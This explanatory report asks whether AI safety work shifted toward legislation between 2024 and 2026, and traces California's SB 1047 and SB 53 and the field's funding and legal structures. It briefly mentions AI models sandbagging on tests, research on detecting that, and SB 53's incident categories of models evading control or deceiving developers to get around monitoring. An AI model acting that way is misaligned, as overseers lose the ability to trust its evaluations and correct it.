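# Did AI safety shift toward policy and legislative work, 2024–2026?

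## What do "technical" and "governance" work mean in AI safety?

AI safety is a field of research and public policy that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. People in the field worry that someone might use AI to make biological weapons or attack computer networks, and that AI systems might act on their own in ways nobody can correct. Much of their work concerns general-purpose AI, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models.

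In AI safety, technical work is work on the AI systems themselves, while governance work is on the laws, rules, standards and institutions that shape how companies build those systems and how people use them. Governance work became much more visible between 2024 and 2026, as people concerned with AI safety drafted bills, lobbied legislatures and put money into elections. Whether the field moved toward policy or grew in every direction depends partly on where one draws the line between the two kinds of work and partly on how one defines growth.

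### The kinds of work

Technical AI safety research is work on AI systems themselves, either to make them safer or to measure their dangers. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals that its developers and users intend), interpretability (using a model's internals to work out how it arrives at its outputs) and evaluations (testing what a model can do and how it behaves). One example is detecting sandbagging, which is when a model performs below its real ability during a test. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes how researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that Beaumont directs, experimented with methods to do this.

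AI governance is harder to define. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines it as the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. This definition covers companies' internal rules as well as statutes. People employed in AI governance mostly do policy research or advocacy.

Policy research means studying and drafting possible rules without campaigning for their adoption. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, sought such work in a *Request for Proposals* that closed in January 2026. In the policy development category, the funder wanted government policies detailed enough for policymakers to debate and implement. A typical task would be to write a protocol for reporting AI incidents that specifies which companies must report, what counts as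 an incident and how soon the report is due.

Advocacy starts when someone tries to get the protocol adopted. An advocate might take the draft to a legislator's aide, ask to have it included in a bill, and respond when AI companies object. Advocates also sponsor bills and organize members of the public to contact their representatives. One person can do both jobs in the same week, and many policy organizations employ people for each.

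Field-building means training, recruiting and supporting people who will work on AI safety. Funders often call it "capacity-building." Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* lists programs including MATS, a research program in Berkeley, California, and the online courses of BlueDot, a training organization. BlueDot teaches one course on technical AI safety and another on AI governance, so funding for BlueDot can't be classed as wholly technical or wholly governance. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that the line between building capacity and doing the work directly can be fuzzy.

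### Work that fits both descriptions

Evaluations are the hardest work to classify as either technical or governance. For example, testing whether a model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen is technical research, because it requires machine-learning engineers and biologists, and it measures an AI system. But a regulator may need the same result to decide which models a rule should cover, or whether a company has complied with one.

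Reuel and colleagues use the term "technical AI governance" for technical analysis and tools that support governance. They sort open problems by six capacities, such as assessing and verifying, and four targets: data, computing hardware, models and deployment. The problems include confirming where AI chips are located, giving outside auditors access to a model, and making evaluations reliable. They distinguish this work from AI safety research because it does not aim to make AI systems safer directly. That distinction is sensible for a researcher choosing a topic, but much less useful to someone counting staff from the outside, who can see that a person runs evaluations but usually not what the results are for.

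Funders' categories don't clearly separate technical from governance work either. In its governance call, Coefficient Giving gave model evaluations as an example under two headings, technical AI governance and the policies of frontier companies. Its capacity-building page lists "model evaluation and forecasting" as a separate field from technical alignment research and from governance and policy.

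Whether evaluations count as technical or governance work can considerably change governance's share of the field. In a hypothetical field of 300 technical and 100 governance staff, 40 of the technical staff might run evaluations. Counting those 40 as governance staff would raise governance from 25% to 35% of the field without anyone changing jobs.

Government institutes also combine technical and governance work, by design. The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after their release, does its own research on safeguards and alignment, funds outside researchers, and informs policymakers in Britain and allied countries. It employs more than 100 technical staff alongside policy and strategy teams. According to Beaumont, it also ran exercises and briefings in 2025 to help government departments plan for emerging capabilities.

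Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In this work, NIST now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where others write "AI". According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's duties include evaluating models for national security risks, helping industry develop voluntary standards, and representing US interests abroad against regulation the government considers burdensome, which is political work. In November 2026 the center asked for public comment on a draft document, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. Writing good practices for measuring it requires knowledge of experimental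 design, and the result is the kind of guidance governance specialists want adopted.

Control of the center has also moved closer to the White House. In spring 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage it, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

### US legal forms and what foundations can fund

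In the United States, the line between policy research and advocacy matters legally because an organization's legal form determines how much it may lobby and who can easily fund that lobbying.

Most research groups and think tanks are 501(c)(3) organizations, named after a section of the tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, the organization may not support or oppose candidates, and lobbying may not make up a substantial part of its activities. The IRS, the federal tax agency, judges what is substantial case by case, looking at the time and money the organization spends on lobbying.

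Many charities prefer a fixed limit, which they can elect under the "expenditure test". The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the formula:

- 20% of the first $500,000 that the charity spends on its exempt purposes in a year;
- 15% of the next $500,000;
- 10% of the next $500,000;
- 5% of anything above $1.5 million, up to a ceiling of $1 million in lobbying.

A charity that spends $2 million a year may therefore spend $250,000 of it on lobbying, and one that spends $10 million may spend $650,000. The limit stops rising once a charity's annual spending reaches $17 million. A charity that exceeds its limit in one year owes a 25% tax on the excess, and one that lobbies excessively over four years can lose its tax exemption.

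A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organization, has far more freedom than a 501(c)(3). According to the IRS, it may make lobbying its primary activity if the legislation relates to its program. It may also take some part in elections, as long as this is not its main activity. However, its donors get no charitable deduction. Advocacy groups therefore often run two organizations, a 501(c)(3) for research and education and a 501(c)(4) for lobbying.

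Super PACs exist to spend money on elections. An ordinary political action committee can take at most $5,000 a year from an individual and give at most $5,000 to a candidate per election. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Court rulings in 2010 created this arrangement, as the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024) explains. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes that the original source of the money can stay hidden, for example when the reported donor is another organization.

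Private foundations, which typically get their money from one family or company, face the tightest rules. They owe excise taxes on what they spend on lobbying or political campaigns, though the IRS makes an exception for nonpartisan analysis, study and research. A foundation can therefore fund a report on how to regulate frontier models without owing the tax, but would owe it if it hired a lobbyist to get the report's proposals into law.

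Foundations can support charities that lobby, within limits. Under the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a foundation may fund a public charity's general work, and the charity may use some of the money to lobby, as long as the foundation did not earmark the grant for lobbying. A grant is earmarked if it depends on a written or oral agreement that the charity will use it to lobby, according to Alliance for Justice's *Grants and Lobbying What Funders Need Grantees to Know* (2024). A foundation can also fund a specific project that includes lobbying, as long as the grant does not exceed the non-lobbying part of the project's budget, according to the IRS's *Specific project grants*. If a project costs $500,000 and includes $100,000 of lobbying, the foundation may give up to $400,000.

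These rules push foundation money toward research, technical or otherwise, and leave much of the cost of lobbying and elections to individual donors. They also make spending harder to measure. A list of foundation grants tends to miss advocacy that individuals paid for, and a general support grant to a policy group may pay for lobbying that the grant's description leaves out.

### The position at the start of 2024

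OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months AI had become a regular subject of news and politics. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement by another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ministers and legislators now wanted to talk to AI governance specialists, who had spent years writing for a small readership.

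The British government convened the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit aimed to identify next steps for "the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government (2023) presented as a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks of frontier AI. The declaration did not bind anyone to a particular rule. The scientific report and the safety institute set up around it probably had a more lasting effect. The summit commissioned the report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and it began the series that includes *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Ministers also told the UK Parliament that they had launched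 the world's first AI Safety Institute to build the state's capacity for safety testing and research.

The United States announced its own institute on the summit's first day. Sandle and Shepardson (2023) reported in *US to launch its own AI safety institute* that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo asked people in academia and industry to take part.

Both institutes later dropped "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with more emphasis on national security, as the trade association techUK (2025) noted. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). It took its present name in 2026.

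In January 2024, Europe was closest to binding law. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states had reached a political agreement on the EU AI Act in December 2023, and the formal votes followed in spring 2024. In the United States, neither Congress nor any state had passed a law aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models. People who wanted to do legislative work on AI safety had a receptive audience and two new government institutes to deal with, but almost no statutes to build on.

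### Three meanings of "grew faster"

A claim that governance grew faster than technical research from that starting point may refer to percentage growth, the number of people or dollars added, or a change in share of the total. In the earlier invented field of 300 technical and 100 governance staff, for example, each side might hire 100 people.

| | Start | Added | End | Growth | Share at start | Share at end |
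|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 100 | 400 | 33% | 75% | 67% |
| Governance | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100% | 25% | 33% |

Technical and governance work added the same number of people, but governance grew three times as fast in percentage terms, largely because it started from a smaller base. Its share of the field rose from a quarter to a third.

When a field has only two parts, the part that grows by a higher percentage always gains share, but the other part can still add more people. If technical teams had grown from 300 people to 500 and governance teams from 100 to 200, two thirds of the recruits would have gone into technical research, but governance would have doubled while technical research grew by 67%. Whether new staff would have gone "disproportionately" to governance depends on the baseline, since a third of the recruits is less than an even split but more than the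 quarter of the field that governance made up beforehand.

When there is a third category, governance can grow faster than technical research and still become a smaller share of the whole. For example, adding 50 field-builders to the original 400 people makes governance 22% of the total. If technical staff then grow by 10% to 330, governance staff by 20% to 120, and field-builders from 50 to 150, governance's share falls to 20%.

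A staff count covers the people employed on a given date, whereas grants arrive over a period, and a single large multi-year grant can dominate the year in which the funder announces it. The categories for both staff and money have to stay the same from one count to the next. If a researcher files the 40 evaluators under technical work in the first count and under governance in the second, governance appears to have grown by 40% even though no one was hired.

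## What did the fight over California's SB 1047 involve, and what did it leave behind?

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing catastrophes. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. The Legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. AI safety groups, including several that do technical research, had joined the public fight to pass the bill.

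### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to developers of "covered models". Until 2027, a model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on extra data) created a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset the computation thresholds every year. The agency could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation.

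The bill dealt with four kinds of "critical harm":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it with intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
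- other grave harms of comparable severity to public safety and security.

Harm did not count if the model had only provided information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Under SB 1047, before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe when the developer would order a shutdown and how it would test for the risk of critical harm, including the risk that someone would modify the model after training. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and put senior staff in charge of compliance.

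Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

A "full shutdown" meant stopping training and shutting down every copy or derivative of the model that the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The bill would also have required companies that operate large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to cut those customers off.

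Starting in 2026, developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have required a senior officer to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. Such incidents included the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves).

The attorney general could sue over violations, seeking penalties and damages, and could ask for an injunction before any harm occurred. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared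 with those of similar developers.

Under the bill, employees could report to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe that their employer was breaking the rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if no law had been broken. The bill prohibited retaliation against them and extended the protection to contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. It also created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations, and a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The CalCompute provisions depended on the Legislature funding them in a later budget.

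### How amendments changed the bill

The bill's test was more demanding at first. The March version, as described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, and certify this under penalty of perjury. A developer who could not do so had to adopt safeguards before training.

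The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), which led a coalition of trade associations against the bill, called a later version of this test a catch-22, because a developer had to test a model before training it but could not test it until it was trained. CalChamber overstated the problem when it claimed that this prevented developers from training frontier models, since a developer who could not claim the exemption could still train under safeguards. But its basic complaint was sound. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) also found it confusing to ask for an assessment of a model that did not yet exist. In June the committee removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to assess the model's risks.

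| | March version | June, with the committee's amendments | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models covered | Over 10^26 FLOP, or expected to perform similarly | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | Same as June |
| Fine-tuned models covered | No separate threshold | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and over $10 million |
| Standard for the developer | Reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities, or adopt safeguards | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
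| State oversight | New Frontier Model Division | The division, under a five-member board | Nine-member board and an existing agency |
| Outside audits | As appropriate | Mandatory from 2028 | Mandatory from 2026 |
| Certification | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, with no mention of perjury |
| Large civil penalties | No harm needed | No harm needed | Only after harm or an imminent threat |

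Most of the changes in the last column date from August, and many of them match requests from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only with substantial changes. The company wanted the state to require developers to publish a safety protocol but let them decide its contents. A developer would share liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best practices for preventing catastrophic risks, so detailed rules enforced before any harm occurred might be wrong.

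The Legislature dropped the Frontier Model Division, the references to perjury and a section on uniform pricing for computing power, as Anthropic had asked. It also adopted a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning and made the quality of a company's protocol relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care. But it kept the broad whistleblower protections, the identity checks on cloud customers and the 72-hour reporting deadline, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. In a second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was now halfway between its own proposal and the original. The company thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain.

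### From committee to the governor's desk

FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the recorded votes:

| Date in 2024 | Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32 | 1 |
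| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8 | 0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| 29 August | Senate, accepting the Assembly's amendments | 30 | 9 |

Announcements from Senator Scott Wiener's office at the time gave slightly different totals. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* put the Assembly vote at 49 to 15, and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* put the last Senate vote at 29 to 9.

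The bill lost votes over the summer even though the amendments met many of its critics' objections. In the Senate, opposing votes rose from one to nine. The Legislature never overrode the veto. An override would have required two thirds of each house, including 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received.

### Sponsors, supporters and opponents

SB 1047 had three sponsors. In California, a bill's sponsors are usually outside organizations that propose it or work for its passage, while its author is a legislator.

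The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, which organized the 2023 statement on extinction risk. In its letter to the Assembly, the fund argued that sensible rules for the most powerful systems would protect Californians and national security, and that the bill would help academics and start-ups compete. The center also promoted the bill to its readers, and its *AI Safety Newsletter #40* cited polling in which 82% of California voters supported the bill's core provisions. Most respondents to such polls have never read the bill, so the results depend heavily on how the pollster describes it.

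Encode Justice, a youth-led advocacy group now called Encode, stressed that the bill would affect few companies. In its letter to the Assembly, it pointed out that no publicly known model yet met the bill's threshold, and that President Biden's executive order on AI had already treated such models as a national security matter.

Economic Security California Action, an economic policy group, had a particular interest in public computing. After the veto, its *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) presented the loss of CalCompute alongside the loss of the safety rules. The sponsors also had some part in the bill's wording, since the Assembly committee relied on "the author and sponsors" to explain what the exemption for publicly available information was meant to cover. The legislative record does not show which group drafted which provision.

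In June the committee listed 39 organizations in support, including the sponsors, and 19 opposed. The supporters included the union council SEIU California and several groups known mainly for technical AI safety research or training, such as Redwood Research, FAR AI, Apart Research and MATS. The technical groups' support shows that they were willing to take a public position on legislation. It is little evidence of how they used their staff, because signing a letter can take little time.

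By the end of August the balance had reversed. According to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*, a Senate analysis listed more than 150 organizations and individuals against the bill, outnumbering supporters by more than three to one. That implies about 50 supporters at most, so the opposition had grown several times over while the number of supporters had grown little.

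Google, Meta, OpenAI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, San Francisco Mayor London Breed and several Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the August amendments but still saw substantial problems in the bill's design. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, also objected, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*. Supporters outside the sponsoring groups included Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk (CalMatters, 2024).

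### The main objections and the replies

Many critics worried about open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and modify. CalChamber argued that the shutdown requirement and liability for other people's misuse would discourage companies from publishing models. The Assembly committee answered the shutdown objection by limiting the requirement to models the developer controlled, and assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain a kill switch.

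The liability objection was harder to answer. Under the June version, the original developer remained responsible for a copy that someone else had fine-tuned, unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly a third of the minimum for a new covered model. The committee doubted that developers could do this. It cited OpenAI's statement that 50 to 100 examples can begin to change a model's behavior, and estimated that this many examples would contain roughly 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Leaked figures suggested that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many.

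The bill's final text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative of the original model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded cheap fine-tuning, which open developers had most reason to worry about, though that may have been a drafting error. The original model's developer still had to test for the risks of later modification.

Start-up founders also opposed the bill because they thought it could stifle innovation. In June, Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) described their growing campaign against it. The trade group Chamber of Progress warned in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that technology companies would leave the state. Supporters replied that a company spending less than $100 million on computing power for a model had no duties as a developer. Cheaper computing would not have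 brought small companies under the bill either, because a model had to meet both the cost and computation thresholds.

The bill could still have hurt a start-up indirectly if it had led a large company not to publish a model that the start-up wanted to build on. How likely that was depended on how courts would have interpreted "reasonable care," which nobody could predict.

The bill's final text required developers to take reasonable care and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. A developer who took proper precautions could have complied even if a disaster followed. Some opponents confused this standard with a guarantee. Even after the veto, CalChamber's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI* (2025) described the bill as trying to make developers guarantee that their models would never result in certain harms.

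CalChamber also objected that the bill regulated AI technology instead of its high-risk uses. Under a use-based law, a hospital or bank might have duties when it used AI to make important decisions, while the developer of a general-purpose model would have few. Anthropic gave a good reply in its July letter. A laptop manufacturer can't realistically stop a terrorist from using a laptop to plan an attack, but an AI developer can train its model to refuse to help, so it makes sense to give the developer some responsibility for catastrophic misuse. For many other harms, such as discrimination in lending, the context matters more and CalChamber's approach is stronger.

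Finally, opponents wanted Congress to act instead of California. In its March letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, CalChamber (2024) warned that SB 1047 would add confusion to already fragmented AI rules. Supporters answered that the federal government had not done enough. Wiener also argued that the bill asked companies only to do the safety testing they had already promised. After OpenAI opposed the bill, he said in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) that the company had not criticized a single provision.

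### Was size a good reason for the veto?

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with the bill's supporters that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the claim that the state had no role. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to basic functions if a large system performed them.

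He was right that size is an imperfect guide to danger. The Assembly committee had made a similar point in June, saying that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP might one day be able to cause critical harm, while models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless. The final bill let the Government Operations Agency adjust the computation threshold from 2027, but not lower the $100 million minimum, so a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train would have stayed outside the law until the Legislature amended it.

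But the threshold could be useful without measuring danger precisely, because it determined which developers had to test their models, and testing would then show how dangerous each model was. Developers can estimate computation and cost before training begins, but they can't fully test a model until it exists. If small models also needed rules, the Legislature could have added them later. The veto left both large and small models without the bill's safeguards.

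The complaint about basic functions is weaker. A developer would have had to follow the protocol even if it planned only mundane uses for a model, but the duties concerned mass casualties and comparable disasters. They did not require a separate safety review each time a business used the model to summarize its email. A general-purpose model that can summarize email might also be able to help someone make a weapon, so its intended use doesn't determine how dangerous it is.

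Economic concerns may also have mattered. Newsom began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Pluribus News reported that Adam Kovacevich, the head of Chamber of Progress, had predicted the veto because, in his view, the governor saw the technology industry as vital to the state's economy. The veto is consistent with that explanation but does not prove what motivated Newsom.

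### What the campaign cost

California's lobbying records do not show how much either side spent on SB 1047. According to LAist, organizations that hire lobbyists must report their spending every quarter but do not have to break it down by bill. LAist also reports that Google's filing for the third quarter of 2024 covered more than 30 bills, as well as lobbying of the governor's office and several agencies.

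CalChamber spent a little under $1.2 million in the first quarter of 2024 lobbying on more than 100 bills and several agencies, KQED reported. That total doesn't show how much went to SB 1047, and the fight over the bill became most intense after the quarter ended. Chamber of Progress and TechNet, another trade group that opposed SB 1047, each reported nearly $200,000 of California lobbying on other bills in the first half of 2025, according to Tech Policy Press.

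The same problem applies to the sponsors' filings. They could give a reliable figure only if a group had lobbied on nothing else, and they would still omit much of the public campaign. The number of registered opponents doesn't mean the opposition spent three times as much, since one technology company can outspend dozens of small nonprofits.

The record of who worked on the campaign is also patchy, and nobody appears to have published a count of the staff on either side. OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist in spring 2024, as KQED reported, but it was also lobbying against a bill on AI discrimination, so the hire can't be attributed to SB 1047 alone. On the other side, Landon Klein, the Future of Life Institute's director of US policy, backed the bill and had previously worked for the Assembly's privacy committee. In his case, an AI safety group recruited someone with legislative experience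 rather than moving a technical researcher into policy.

### What outlasted the veto

The clearest consequence was the governor's expert group. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that Newsom announced on the day of the veto that he had enlisted leading specialists to help the state. They included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, according to California Compute. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) confirms that Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models after the veto to devise a framework for regulating such models.

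Senator Scott Wiener's office said that his next bill, SB 53, enacted the working group's recommendations on publishing safety protocols, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Wiener had a political reason to emphasize this, since he needed the signature of Governor Newsom, who had appointed the group. SB 1047 had already included all three ideas, as well as CalCompute, which SB 53 revived. The working group probably made these ideas easier for Newsom to accept.

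The coalition initially stayed together after the veto. The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, said in a joint statement on the day of the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), that their side was committed to further AI safety legislation. Before the veto, Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, had told Pluribus News that 2024 had been a "huge learning year" and that she did not expect interest in AI legislation to fade.

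There is less evidence about the bill's influence in other states. Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that advises lawmakers, predicted that legislators elsewhere would copy SB 1047 or propose something similar, according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. But a similar bill in another state could have arisen from the same public concern about AI rather than from SB 1047.

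The main evidence linking SB 1047 to later hiring and new organizations is timing. The sponsoring groups and other policy organizations grew after 2024, and the bill plausibly gave them experience and contacts and gave donors a reason to fund them. But they might have grown anyway as AI became more capable and more politically important. Showing that the bill caused a particular hire or new organization would require a grant record, a job description or an account from the founders that connects the two.

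## How did SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act become law?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act were the first US state laws aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act that December, on condition that legislators rewrite it to resemble California's law. Both laws require large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents, but neither prohibits them from releasing a dangerous model.

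### From liability to transparency

The expert group that Newsom convened after the veto released a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025) lists what the group asked lawmakers to consider in March:

- requiring AI companies to disclose risks and vulnerabilities;
- having an independent third party evaluate models;
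- protecting whistleblowers;
- assessing whether the government needs a system for learning about harmful models.

SB 1047 had contained versions of all four, but its central duty, to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, is not among them.

The final report set out principles for "evidence-based" legislation, according to Inside Global Tech (2025). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, explains the reasoning. AI changes so fast that an early rule may lock in a bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. A transparency law is supposed to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that legislators can use to write better rules later. Companies design their own precautions because they have much of the expertise, and government bodies check their claims. This only works if the evidence is available before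 the harm occurs and the government has enough staff to review it.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was written mainly by people at Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment. Several of them, including Fei-Fei Li and Dawn Song, are computer scientists who kept their university posts. A count of staff by employer would show no movement from technical research into governance, even though these researchers had spent time on policy.

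On 9 July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments that rebuilt SB 53 around the report (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Until then the bill had dealt with whistleblowers and the CalCompute computing cluster.

The bill then became narrower. The July version would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation and would have extended whistleblower protections to contractors as well as employees, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law leaves it to the Legislature to change the definition and protects a smaller group of employees. Amendments made to address opponents' concerns included a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later Assembly analysis. The Senate gave final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

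### What SB 53 requires

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including any later fine-tuning. It sets no minimum training cost. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliated companies.

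The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done at least one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
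- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten topics. They include how the company decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The company chooses the content but must follow it, and the state can seek a penalty if it doesn't. The company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

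Anthropic had asked for much the same approach in SB 1047. SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, as the company had wanted.

When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The working group had proposed independent evaluation, but SB 53 only requires companies to describe any such evaluation they arrange. Large developers must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

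All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES. The law recognizes four kinds:

- unauthorized access to model weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

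If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, to federal authorities or within the company. If an employee shows that retaliation contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

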